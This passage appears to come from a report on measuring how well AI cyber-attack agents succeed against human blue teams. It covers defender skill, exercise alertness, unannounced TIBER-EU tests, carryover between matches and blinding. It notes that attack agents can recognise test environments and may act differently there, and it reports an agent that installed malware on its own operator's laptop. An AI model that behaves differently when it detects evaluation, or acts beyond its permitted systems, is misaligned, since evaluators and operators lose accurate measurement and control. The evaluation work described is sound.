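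Buchler, La Fleur and colleagues (2018), in *Cyber Teaming and Role Specialization in a Cyber Security Defense Competition*, looked for a link between teamwork and results at the 2017 Mid-Atlantic collegiate competition. Eight teams of eight students took part. An observer sat with each team and rated it on 13 statements about topics such as communication, leadership and the division of tasks. The students also reported their skills and years of competition experience.

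Teams whose members covered more roles tended to keep more services running, which fits the idea that a team needs a broad range of skills. But none of the measures strongly predicted the score for withstanding the red team, which is the result closest to what a test of an attack agent would measure. If anything, teams that communicated less did better against the attackers, but the data are also compatible with the opposite.

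The observers' ratings have problems. Their scores for leadership and communication correlated at 0.95, so the researchers had to leave leadership out of the main analysis. The observers were probably recording a general impression of whether a team was working well. A large screen by the play area also showed the teams' service scores throughout the contest, so an observer could easily have rated a team's teamwork highly because it was winning.

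At the previous year's competition, the same research group had used wearable sensors to record when team members met face to face. Teams that met less often did better at keeping services running and reporting incidents, while teams that met more often did better on injects. A directive leader seemed to help with incident reports, and a consensus-seeking leader with injects. If these patterns are real, a single teamwork score would not suit every purpose, and an evaluator should observe teams while they respond to an intrusion.

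### Job titles and years of experience

A job title is a weak measure of a defender's skill because employers use the same title for different work. One "security analyst" investigates intrusions every night, while another mostly prepares for audits. Years of experience are also a weak measure, since a defender may see fewer real intrusions in ten years at a quiet company than in one year at an incident response firm.

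Buchler and colleagues sorted student teams by their mix of skills into novice, proficient and expert groups. The proficient and expert teams had similar average experience, at 3.2 and 3.4 years. They differed in how many members still described themselves as in training, which was half on the proficient teams and few or none on the expert teams.

In a study of eight teams, years of experience explained only about 1% of the variation in how well teams withstood the red team, though experience showed some connection with keeping services running. A study this small could easily miss a large effect, but it gives an evaluator little basis for assuming that a team with twice the experience is much harder to attack.

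Defenders' own opinions of their skill aren't a reliable substitute either. Tammsoo interviewed members of four of the 18 blue teams at Locked Shields 2024 and compared their answers with the official scores. The last column of the table shows the total points each team lost to attacks on its computers, networks and web services.

| Team | Members | Newcomers | Own view of expertise | Own view of preparation | Points lost to attacks |
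|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 118 | 30–50% | Medium | Okay | 6,361 |
| H | 240 | 60–70% | High | Okay | 9,610 |
| J | 285 | 30–40% | High | Very good | 4,291 |
| P | 205 | 30–50% | High | Very good | 4,658 |
| Average of all 18 | – | – | – | – | 8,938 |

Teams H and J both considered themselves highly expert, but H lost more than twice as many points as J. It also lost about 50% more than F, which had half as many people and rated its own expertise lower. Team H had many newcomers because it wanted to give as many people as possible experience of the exercise. A team's goals can therefore affect its results as much as its talent does.

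The teams' results match their preparation better than their expertise. This is plausible because J and P held full rehearsals, and J found in rehearsal that some of its automation from earlier years no longer worked on the new network. However, the interviews took place about nine months after the exercise, when everyone knew the scores, so people on successful teams may have remembered their preparation more favorably. For F and H, the opinions also come from only one person each.

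Even the well-prepared team J lost points because of a misunderstanding that no test of individual knowledge would have predicted. The team had written a script to block an early set of attacks, but nobody ran it.

### How the choice of team can reverse a ranking

Differences between blue teams can change which agent comes out ahead, which does more harm than raising or lowering every agent's win rate by the same amount. In an invented example, a fast agent rushes to its objective and sets off many alerts, while a quiet agent takes all night and sets off few. The table gives each agent's assumed true win rate, as a percentage of matches, against four kinds of blue team.

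| Blue team | Fast agent wins | Quiet agent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Responds quickly but rarely searches the logs | 20% | 60% |
| Searches thoroughly but needs approval to act | 70% | 30% |
| Novices | 85% | 80% |
| Experts | 15% | 10% |

An evaluator who hired only the quick responders would report that the quiet agent was three times as successful as the fast agent. One who hired only the thorough searchers would report that the fast agent was more than twice as successful as the quiet one. Each result would be correct for the team tested, but more matches against the same team would only make the evaluator more confident in a ranking that reverses against the other team.

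Averaging with the earlier formula doesn't settle which agent ranks higher, because changing the weights can also reverse the ranking. If 60% of firms had quick responders and 40% had thorough searchers, the fast agent would win 40% of its matches and the quiet agent 48%. With the proportions reversed, the fast agent would win 50% and the quiet agent 42%.

In the last two rows, the fast agent is slightly better against both novices and experts. But if it happened to face only the experts while the quiet agent faced only the novices, it would look much worse, winning 15% of its matches while the quiet agent won 80%. Evaluators can avoid this error by testing both agents against the same teams. That would not remove the reversal in the first two rows, which comes from real differences in what the agents and teams are good at.

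### Human teams with AI assistance

AI assistance makes a team's skill less stable, because the assistance can change overnight while the people stay the same. A human blue team's skill now depends partly on which models it uses, how many tokens it can spend on them and how practised its members are in using them. Two groups of equally good analysts may perform very differently if one can afford to have a model read every alert and the other runs out of tokens partway through the test.

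Defenders' use of AI is a source of variance that has grown quickly. At Locked Shields 2024, one member of the winning team, team P, used a language model to answer messages from simulated users, and team J decided afterwards that it needed people with AI expertise. Two years later, at the collegiate Western Regional, every student team had an allowance of Claude use. There is still little evidence of how much such help changes a human team's chance of stopping an intruder. It might narrow the gap between novices and experts by supplying knowledge that novices lack, or widen it because experts are more likely to notice when a model is wrong.

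Defenders may also gain less from AI at work than they do in a contest. In September 2026, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. An attacker's problems are largely technical, and success is easy to recognise because the exploit works or the malicious software contacts its owner. Chismon pointed out that defensive work often has no such clear sign of success for an automated system to aim at (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

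Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack may have no consequences for the attacker, but a bad firewall rule or patch can stop a business from working. Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Defenders also face organisational obstacles. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, lists the NCSC's examples, such as getting money to replace an old server, finding a time to install patches and getting approval for a firewall change.

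Chismon's argument is persuasive about the consequences of mistakes but less persuasive about the clear signals attackers get. An attack agent can tell that an exploit has worked, but it usually can't tell whether an analyst has noticed and is watching it. Attackers may therefore lose some of their advantage in feedback against live defenders. The post is also an expert's argument, not a measurement. Martin notes that in the three months after intelligence agencies warned about frontier AI in June, attacks did not visibly rise to match the record number of software patches.

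The main difficulty in designing a test is that a cyber range has no customers to disrupt and no board to answer to. A blue team there can let its AI agents isolate machines and change firewall rules without asking anyone, even if the team's employer would never allow it. The attack agent would then lose more matches on the range than against the same team at work.

Evaluators could reduce this problem by giving the AI the permissions it would have in the firms they want to learn about. The NCSC suggests judging the risk of an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By that standard, a model might be allowed to summarise alerts and isolate a single laptop on its own, but need an analyst's approval to disconnect the payroll server. Evaluators would also have to record each team's model versions, spending and hours of practice.

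Evaluators could give every team the same AI models and budget, which would remove some of the variance between teams. But a team that has spent a year with one assistant may do worse with another, so the test would partly measure how quickly people adapt to new tools. Testing each team with and without its own AI would show how much the AI contributes, but it would require twice as many matches.

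### Four ways to deal with differences in skill

The best remedy depends on whether evaluators want to compare agents or forecast how often an attack would succeed. Each of the four main options involves a trade-off.

Evaluators can screen defenders with a short task before the match. Analysts might spend an hour sorting 220 recorded events, 20 of them malicious. If one analyst finds 18 of the 20 but raises 30 false alarms, and another finds 14 and raises two, a single percentage would not show both differences. Evaluators should record detections, false alarms and time separately. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's findings suggest that the task should also include a complete incident, because people who are good at judging single events may be less good at recognising an attack.

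Evaluators who screen defenders with a live attacker also need to run that attacker with nobody defending. In some of their early experiments, Nyberg and colleagues thought the software defenders were stopping an attacking tool that was actually malfunctioning. They discovered the fault only when a defender that did nothing also scored well. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to check the attacker. Without such a check, evaluators could put a mediocre team in the expert group because the attacker it faced had failed.

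Screening defenders with individual tasks takes less effort than running a match, but it doesn't measure teamwork, leadership or knowledge of the network. A group task would measure more of this but take more effort. If evaluators use the scores to exclude weak teams, their results won't show how the AI would perform against the many firms whose teams are weak.

A fixed reference team faces every agent, so a change in the results is more likely to come from the agent. This is probably the most practical way to compare successive models, especially if two teams with different strengths are used, because they could reveal a reversal like the one in the table. But two teams can't represent a whole industry. Their members will also learn from each match, and some will leave. If they use AI assistance, updating that AI changes the team, as it does with AI stand-ins.

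To forecast results for an industry, evaluators need to sample defender teams from a stated population. For example, they might list 300 hospital security teams and invite 15 at random. The result would then apply to hospitals, within a wide margin of error, but only if most of the invited teams agreed to take part.

Refusals can skew a sample toward stronger defenders, as Tammsoo's study illustrates. He meant to collect data from all 18 blue teams but obtained full interviews from only four. Those four lost an average of 6,230 points to attacks, about 30% fewer than the average for all 18, and two of them finished in the top three. Hospitals that agreed to face an attack agent might likewise be those most confident of stopping it, in which case the test would underestimate the danger to the rest. Evaluators could check for this by asking teams that decline the test to complete at least the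 screening task.

The last option is to report results separately by skill band, such as novice, intermediate and expert. Readers can then find the band closest to their own team, and a change in the mix of teams doesn't hide a change in the agent. But the results are less precise because each band contains fewer matches. If 24 matches against 24 different teams are split evenly into three bands, each band has only eight. An agent that won four of eight could have a true win rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

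Bands can also hide the differences that matter most. The quick responders and the thorough searchers in the invented table might both count as intermediate, even though the two agents rank in opposite order against them. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing separate scores for detection and response. Either way, they should assign teams to bands before the matches, because afterwards it would be easy to decide that a team the agent had beaten must have been novices.

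## Exercise alertness compared with routine security work

A blue team that performs expertly in a match may be mediocre during an ordinary week. Defenders in a match know that an attack is coming and roughly when, and they have little else to do during it. Company analysts work long shifts in which usually nobody attacks, and they spend much of that time closing false alarms. An attack agent's win rate in matches may therefore poorly predict its success against the same people at work.

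*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs certain security tests at large financial firms, warns that staff who know about a test would probably be "more observant and alert than during normal working conditions", and that this would alter the outcome.

### Four differences between a match and a normal shift

Exercise conditions can change the result through four mechanisms, which mostly push it in the same direction.

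| Mechanism | In a match | On a routine shift | Effect of match conditions on the agent's measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency of attack | An attack is almost certain | Attacks are rare and come without notice | Lowers it |
| Decline of attention over time | The match is usually short | Shifts are long and repetitive | Lowers it, less so in long matches |
| Alert workload | A range without real users may raise few false alarms | False alarms are common | Usually lowers it |
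| Freedom to take drastic action | No real business suffers | Outages cost money and need approval | Lowers it |

Workload is the least predictable of the four. At Locked Shields, where each team may face about 500 attacks in two days, an agent could go unnoticed because the defenders are busy with other attackers. Defenders also know the exercise network less well than their own, which helps the agent. Even so, a win rate from an announced match probably understates how often the agent would succeed against the same team on a normal shift.

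Evidence on how freely defenders can act comes mainly from interviews. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, where analysts monitor networks. An analyst at a company that monitors other firms' networks said, "We don't have the authority to shut down communications". Another said that keeping systems available came first because outages lead to fines. In an exercise on a cyber range, both might disconnect a suspicious server within a minute.

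Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. New detection software raised an alarm about the attackers' malware, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Target's security staff had also switched off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. During an exercise, the whole team would probably have paid attention to an alarm like that.

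### How often people miss rare targets

Observers tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images somewhat like those seen by airport baggage screeners. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, tested whether people who miss rare targets have failed to see them. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Without corrections, the miss rate rose from 10% when half the displays contained a tool to 31% when only 2% did. With corrections, it rose from 4% to 10%, a difference that chance could explain. Many of the misses without corrections were slips by people who had become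 used to answering "no" and pressed the key too soon.

This is a serious objection to applying the effect to network defence, because an analyst may spend several minutes on an alert and can often reopen it. But some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which encourages them to decide quickly and not look again.

Results from medicine, where experts also take their time, are mixed. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found specialists missed 30% of cancers in breast scans when cancers were as rare as in normal clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when cases were common. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence. Training and careful reading don't reliably protect people from the prevalence effect, but the effect doesn't appear in every expert task.

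Real intrusions may be much rarer than the targets in most experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) used a task closer to computer security, in which participants did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, when each person received about three. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", in which people become more likely to miss the remaining attacks as automated filters stop more of the others. A filter that removes false alarms should have the opposite effect, because it makes real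 attacks a larger share of what analysts see. An AI assistant may both stop attacks and remove false alarms, so its effect on an analyst's alertness is hard to predict.

### Attention during a long watch

Attention can decline in less than an hour. In *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues asked 24 volunteers to watch a list of network addresses for 40 minutes and press a key when two entries matched. The volunteers caught about 80% of the matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69% in the last.

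The speed of the display made an even larger difference. Volunteers caught 89% of matches when the list changed eight times a minute and 66% when it changed 16 times. Rarity hardly mattered at the slower speed, but at the faster speed volunteers caught 77% when matches appeared in 20% of updates and only 56% when they appeared in 5%. This interaction narrowly missed statistical significance, with six people in each condition. If it is real, a quiet range with frequent attacks makes the defenders' task easier in two ways that reinforce each other.

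Rarity and lapses of attention are also hard to separate. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had wandered. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. Mind wandering could explain most of the prevalence effect, although the researchers think rarity probably has some direct effect too. An evaluator who corrected a win rate once for rare attacks and again for fading attention would therefore count part of the same problem twice.

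Laboratory studies are good evidence for the direction of these effects, but not for their size in network defence. Most participants were not analysts, and their targets did not try to hide. An intruder may also leave several traces over a night, while a participant in a search experiment usually sees each picture once. Sawyer and colleagues warn against blindly generalising older research to security work, where screens show far more information, and acknowledge that software could have found the matching addresses in their own task. The rise in misses from 7% to 30% in Wolfe's experiment therefore does not justify adding 23 percentage points to an agent's win rate.

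### How many alerts an analyst must open

The share of alerts that are false varies widely between workplaces. The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is one analyst's estimate. The researchers say it mostly refers to benign triggers, where the software correctly detects something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. In their separate survey of 20 practitioners, one reported that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, while another reported 50 in 200. They also cite a 2019 study in which analysts did not regard false positives as a significant problem.

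A simple calculation shows how much the frequency of attacks affects an analyst's work. Suppose monitoring software raises an alert for 90% of malicious logins and 1% of harmless ones, and each intrusion involves one malicious login. If d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and q the share of logins that are malicious, then:

alerts opened per real intrusion found = 1 + f(1 − q) ÷ (dq)

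The table applies this formula to 10,000 logins on a routine network and 10,000 in an exercise with many attacks. It assumes that analysts open every alert and recognise the real ones.

| | Routine work | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious logins | 1 | 100 |
| Real alerts, on average | 0.9 | 90 |
| False alerts, on average | 100 | 99 |
| Alerts opened per real intrusion found | 112 | 2.1 |

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the routine analyst works for more than nine hours per intrusion found and the exercise analyst for about ten minutes, even though the software is equally accurate in both cases. An exercise with a single intrusion could be just as easy for the analyst if its network produced hardly any false alarms.

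Analysts may also recognise fewer of the real alerts when they are rare. As an illustration, if they missed the same share as the breast-scan specialists did, 12% in the exercise and 30% in routine work, an intruder with one malicious login would escape notice 21% of the time in the exercise (1 − 0.9 × 0.88) and 37% of the time in routine work (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). With three such logins, each detected independently, the figures would fall to about 1% and 5%. Detections are unlikely to be independent, though, because an analyst who has dismissed one alert as routine maintenance may dismiss the next for the same reason.

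Few studies have measured how accurately analysts judge real alerts. One of them, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), reports that 12 employees of one operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. They knew that researchers were asking about each alarm, so they might be less accurate on an ordinary shift.

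### Unannounced tests under TIBER-EU

Testers can avoid exercise alertness by not telling the defenders about the test. Under TIBER-EU, a European Central Bank (ECB) framework, hired attackers imitate criminals or hostile states on the live systems of banks and other financial firms without the defenders being told. Authorities adopt the framework voluntarily, but the Commission's regulation, which follows the same method, makes such tests compulsory for many of the largest financial firms.

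Inside the firm, only the management body and the small control team that runs a test know about it. Outside the firm, only the attackers, the specialists who research likely threats, and the supervising authority know. They all use a code name for the test where possible. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires at least 12 weeks of active testing, and firms normally repeat a test only every three years because of the cost and staff needed.

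The control team has to watch the blue team without alerting it. Under ECB guidance, control teams should arrange a way to learn what the blue team is doing, since their members usually aren't on it. If an employee spots the attackers, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret. It also keeps the response from escalating too far, for example by preventing a call to the police. As a last resort, the test can continue as a limited purple-team exercise.

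After the active phase, the head of the control team tells the blue team that the attack was a test. The attackers have four weeks to write a report. The blue team uses it to write a second report, which matches its own actions against theirs. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides must also replay it together and hold a purple-team exercise.

These tests are much closer to routine work than any match on a range. The blue team has its usual alerts, its usual managers and a real business to protect. But the tests don't produce a clean win rate. The control team may give stuck attackers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, and the ECB says a test does not end in a pass or fail. An evaluator would need to record the time of first detection and count only the stages the attackers completed without help.

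Defenders may also suspect a test if they know their bank is due for one. Hiding the test is a separate matter from hiding whether the attacker is an AI or a person.

### The danger of an attack agent on a live network

The European Commission lists crashes, damage to critical systems and the loss or disclosure of data among the risks of these tests, even when the attackers are human. It also requires firms to consider harm from the blue team's own actions. Defenders who mistake the test for a real attack might shut down a payment system to stop it, which would harm thousands of customers.

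An autonomous agent would make these risks harder to control. The regulation generally relies on experienced people, and requires external attackers to have a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two other qualified testers, and five references. Such a team could supervise an agent, but probably not closely enough. The attackers must report at least weekly, and the ECB recommends daily meetings. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took under five and a half hours, so an agent could reach its target and cause damage even between daily meetings.

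Agents also make mistakes that a professional would be unlikely to make. At the 2026 collegiate final, for example, an agent installed the red team's malware on its operator's laptop. The regulation requires attackers to have kill switches, which could stop an agent on an agreed date or before it left the permitted systems. But a kill switch couldn't restore a deleted record or recall customer data that the agent had already sent to the company hosting its model.

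The extra realism doesn't seem worth this danger when the goal is to measure an agent's ability. Evaluators could instead use human attackers for the unannounced test and keep the agent on a range. If the same attackers later faced the same blue team in an announced match on a similar network, the difference in detection times would roughly estimate the effect of alertness. But some of the difference would come from practice, because the team would have learned from the first test.

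A cheaper option is to add harmless imitations of the agent's traces to a firm's real alert queue, with its managers' approval. This would show how often analysts notice such traces during routine work, but not whether they could stop an agent that was still moving through the network.

### Making matches more like ordinary work

Evaluators can also make matches on a range less predictable by using a long window. Four weeks with three shifts a day gives 84 shifts, so a single attack has about a 1% chance of starting in any given shift. If the organisers guarantee an attack, though, defenders who have waited 25 days know it must start soon.

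A constant daily chance of attack avoids this problem. With a 5% chance each day until an attack starts, the defenders can't use a quiet first week to predict the second. However, about 24% (0.95²⁸) of four-week windows would pass without an attack. Those windows would still provide data on false alarms, but the organisers would have paid for weeks of work without a match. They could reduce the cost by letting analysts watch the range alongside their normal duties, which would also divide their attention more realistically.

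Quiet days give defenders time to get bored, but also time to learn what normal activity looks like on an unfamiliar network. Both effects make the match more realistic, though they may change the agent's win rate in opposite directions. Quiet days still need enough harmless activity to keep analysts busy, because an empty alert queue is not typical of routine work.

Realistic background traffic is hard to create because real false alarms have odd causes. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Designers are unlikely to invent many cases like this, so they should adapt recorded alerts from real firms, with private data removed, and publish the ratio of false to real alerts in each match.

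Deducting points for disrupting services would discourage defenders from disconnecting everything, but losing points is less frightening than stopping a real company's payments. Requiring a manager's approval for drastic actions would reproduce some of the caution and delay of routine security work.

Training just before a match can undo some of this work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm* (2023) describes an earlier study that trained one group on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. Both groups were then tested on a mix that was 32% real, and the first group found more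 threats. A practice day full of attacks could therefore leave a blue team more alert than usual when the match begins.

There is little direct evidence on how well any of these remedies works in a cyber exercise, but evaluators could test the unknown start time fairly easily. They could randomly divide 20 similar teams into two groups, tell one group the hour of the attack and the other only the month, and run the same agent against all of them. If the first group stopped the agent in eight of ten matches and the second in four of ten, announced matches might seriously understate the danger, although with so few teams the gap could be due to chance.

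## Learning across repeated matches and blinding

Skilled blue teams are scarce, so an evaluator will often want to use the same team more than once. The evaluator can restart the attack agent from the same state before each match so that it learns nothing from earlier ones, but the defenders will remember those matches, and after four of them they may be much harder to beat than they were at the start.

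Medical researchers face a similar problem when they give each patient two drugs in turn. They usually leave a gap, known as a washout period, so that the first drug can leave the body. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) points out that a washout often isn't feasible in experiments on software engineers, who would have to unlearn a technique or a tool. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) advises against testing two treatments in turn on the same people when the first may change them permanently, and gives vaccines as an example. Blue teams are more like vaccinated patients, because they may not be able to unlearn what a match taught them.

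### What defenders learn and what fatigue removes

After one match, defenders know which server holds the customer database and which alerts are always false. They also learn the scoring, so if incident reports earn more points than containment, they will start writing reports sooner. And they learn the attacker's habits, such as an agent's tendency to return to a server ten minutes after losing access to it.

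Defenders have less to memorise when the attacks vary. *Хакеры-роботы против живых защитников* (Antipov, 2026) describes Standoff Defend, an online training range run by the Russian security company Positive Technologies. When a team replays one of its scripted scenarios, some of the traces change but the general course of the attack stays the same. In August the company was testing a version in which several AI agents choose their route according to what they find. Even when defenders can't memorise the route, they can still learn habits that the agents show on every route.

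Organisers could vary the matches by telling the agent to imitate a different hacking group in each one, as Balassone and colleagues did when they ran one model under five such profiles. However, changing the instructions makes the agent a different attacker, so the evaluator would have to average the results over all the profiles.

Over repeated matches, defenders learn the network and the scoring, which helps them against any attacker. They also learn the agent's habits, which helps only against that agent and perhaps closely related ones. Evaluators can separate the two effects by bringing in an unfamiliar attacker at the end. Suppose fresh teams need 120 minutes on average to contain either agent A or agent B. After four matches against A, a team contains it in 70 minutes. The team then faces B for the first time, on the same network, and takes 95 minutes. General practice saved the team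 25 minutes, and knowing A saved another 25. The saving from knowing A is worth reporting because real defenders share what they learn about attackers, so an agent that they can easily stop once they know its habits is a less lasting danger.

Fatigue counteracts the benefits of practice. In its published timetable for Standoff 17, a June 2026 competition, Standoff 365 scheduled attackers and defenders to work from 10:00 to 20:00 on three consecutive days before a shorter final. By the third evening, a blue team would know the network well but be tired, while fatigue would not affect an attack agent. If practice and fatigue cancelled out, the team's results would look steady, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that neither had an effect.

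### Traces left on the network

The network can also carry the effects of one match into the next. If two agents attacked the same copy in turn, the second could get credit for the first's work, as when Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on another's progress. Changes that defenders made in Monday's match, such as disabling accounts and adding firewall rules, would make Tuesday's attack harder.

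Evaluators therefore need to reset the range between matches and verify that the reset worked:

1. Rebuild every machine from a saved copy, including the monitoring server and the machine from which the agent works.
2. Compare files, accounts, passwords and firewall rules with a record made before the first match.
3. Delete the agent's notes and saved conversations, and confirm that the model and its software are still the same versions.
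4. Clear anything outside the range that the agent could reach, such as shared storage.
5. Run a short scripted attack with a known result, and investigate if it gets further than it should or not as far.

It is harder to decide what to do with detection rules that the blue team wrote during a match, because a real team would keep them. An evaluator who wants to compare agents should remove them, but one who wants to know how quickly a firm can adapt to an agent should let the team keep them and say so.

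### Reducing the effects of practice

Evaluators can let teams practise before the first scored match. In *Is spreadsheet syntax better than numeric indexing for cell selection?* (2025), a programming experiment, participants began with an unmeasured task so that they could learn the tool before the measured ones. A blue team needs longer, and could practise until its detection and containment times change by less than, say, 5% over three sessions. The practice attacker shouldn't be one of the agents in the test, and the sessions should include quiet hours so that defenders don't start the first match unusually alert.

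Each match should use a fresh network of similar difficulty. Designers can move the objective and change the weaknesses while keeping the size and the monitoring tools the same. To check that the networks are similarly difficult, they can run a reference agent several times on each one without defenders and compare how long it takes to reach the objective. Equal times don't guarantee that the networks are equally hard to defend, because one may raise more false alarms. Each agent being tested should therefore play equally often on each network.

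The order of the attackers also matters. Evaluators should counterbalance it by randomly assigning half the teams to face agent A first and the rest to face agent B first.

Rest between matches removes tiredness, but the team keeps most of what it learned. *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance* (2018) describes experiments with a 30-minute washout between a noisy and a quiet session, and notes that such a break may be too short to remove carryover. For blue teams, no practical break would be long enough. Defenders might forget some details after several months, but by then the team would have changed.

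Using a new team for every match is the only way to fully remove the effects of learning. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* recommends designing a study to avoid carryover where possible, because this is simpler than modelling it afterwards. But using each team only once brings back between-team variance. According to Li and colleagues, a trial that compares people with themselves can in theory be as precise as an ordinary trial with twice as many participants. A reasonable compromise is to let each team face each agent once, then exclude that team from later tests of those agents.

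### Two attackers in two orders

In an invented example of counterbalancing, fresh teams take an average of 100 minutes to contain agent A and 140 to contain agent B, so B is the stronger attacker by 40 minutes. Practice makes every team 30 minutes faster in its second match. Half the teams face A first and half face B first.

| Order | First match | Second match | B's time minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|
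| A then B | A: 100 minutes | B: 110 minutes | 10 |
| B then A | B: 140 minutes | A: 70 minutes | 70 |

An evaluator who used only the first order would put B only 10 minutes ahead, and using only the second would raise that to 70. The true difference is the average of the two, 40 minutes. Subtracting each group's second time from its first gives −10 and 70, and the average of those, 30 minutes, is the effect of practice.

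This works only if meeting A helps a team against B as much as meeting B helps it against A. Suppose both agents use the same unusual tool, and A is so noisy that every team that meets it discovers the tool. Teams that have met A then contain B in 70 minutes instead of 110. Teams that met B first never notice the tool, so their times stay the same. The differences become −30 and 70 minutes, which average 20, half the true figure. Equal carryover in both directions would have had the same effect as practice, and the average would still have been 40.

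The evaluator couldn't detect the error from these averages, because two other explanations would produce the same ones. In the first, there is no carryover, B is really only 20 minutes stronger, and the teams that met A first happened to be 20 minutes faster at everything. In the second, practice of any kind helps more against B than against A. *Using the SOCIO Chatbot for UML Modelling* (2024) says of its own experiment that these explanations may be impossible to tell apart when there are as many sessions as treatments.

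The first matches alone still give the right answer, 140 − 100 = 40, but only by comparing different teams. Li and colleagues report that testing for carryover, then using only the first matches if the test finds any, leads to biased estimates, so evaluators should decide beforehand whether carryover is likely to be small. Frattini and colleagues examined 67 software engineering experiments of this kind, all from papers that cited guidelines on how to analyse them, and found that only about 3% modelled carryover.

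### Blinding the people and the agent

Expectations can distort a result as much as practice can. A blue team that has heard it will face a famous AI model may look for fast, noisy activity and overlook a slow, quiet intrusion. A referee who expects the model to win may decide doubtful calls in its favor.

The people who analyse the results are the easiest to blind. A colleague can label the attackers X and Y until the analysis is complete. Referees are harder to blind because they need to see what the attacker did, but they can score from logs with the names of models and operators removed. The staff who run the agent have to know what it is, so they should have no contact with the defenders during a match.

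Defenders may recognise an AI attacker from its speed, hours or style. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), an early project that used a decoy server to find AI attackers, tested mainly for speed, on the assumption that people would need longer to read and reply. Persistence can be another sign. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* describes an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an AI took about 17,000 actions, most of which achieved nothing. The article argues that no human attacker could keep up that pace for days.

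But ordinary software can also be fast. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) cites the Morris Worm, a self-spreading program that infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours in 1988. An attack that continues all night without a pause suggests an agent, but it could also come from a human team working in shifts.

An attacker's writing style may be the hardest sign of its identity to hide. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for identifying which of 15 models was behind an attack. The researchers built decoy services that required the attacker to write something, such as a record of a change, before giving it what it wanted. The method identified the right model about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for random guessing, partly because some agents stated their model's name when the service asked for it. When the researchers told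 agents to give a false name, the writing still contained useful clues.

An ordinary blue team doesn't have these decoys or writing samples from known models, but its logs do record commands. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier tool that identified the model family from commands in 98% of sessions, with seven models and one scenario. Both methods distinguish one AI from another rather than an AI from a person. *FP-Agent* (2026) found that typing patterns could separate people from AI agents that browse the web. Simple signs can still mislead, because people in that study pressed the delete keys about as often as two of the agents did.

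Mixing in human attacks makes all these signs less reliable. Organisers could toss a coin before each match to decide whether a person or an agent attacks, and let the human attackers use automated tools and work at night. They shouldn't slow the agent to a human pace, because speed is part of the ability they want to measure.

After each match, but before hearing the result, the defenders should guess what attacked them. In 20 such matches, a team guessing at random would be right 15 or more times only about 2% of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the blinding had failed. The results could still be useful if the defenders identified the attacker from the attack itself, since a real firm's analysts would see the same signs. A leak from the organisers would be worse because those analysts would not have that information.

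When the aim is to compare two agents, defenders only need to be unaware of which agent they face. Keeping them unaware gets harder over repeated matches, because they see more of each agent's style.

The attack agent may recognise a test. Pasquini and colleagues describe an attack agent that correctly identified 97% of open-source decoy systems when its instructions listed clues to look for, and 19% when they didn't. A cyber range can have similar giveaways, such as employees who never send an email. An agent that treats the network as fake might take risks it would otherwise avoid, or stop attacking. Evaluators can remove the obvious clues and search the agent's logs for remarks about being in a test. They can also avoid telling it whether a blue team is present.

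### The October 2026 Standoff exercise

*ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a contest that Positive Technologies held at a Russian IT forum, with results announced on 9 October. Security teams from government, banking, retail, telecommunications and other sectors spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and by AI agents. For each attack, they had to reconstruct the path from the point of entry to the intruder's goal and determine whether a human or an autonomous agent was behind it. *ИИ в атаке и защите* (CNews, 2026) describes the mix of human and AI attacks as a first for participants.

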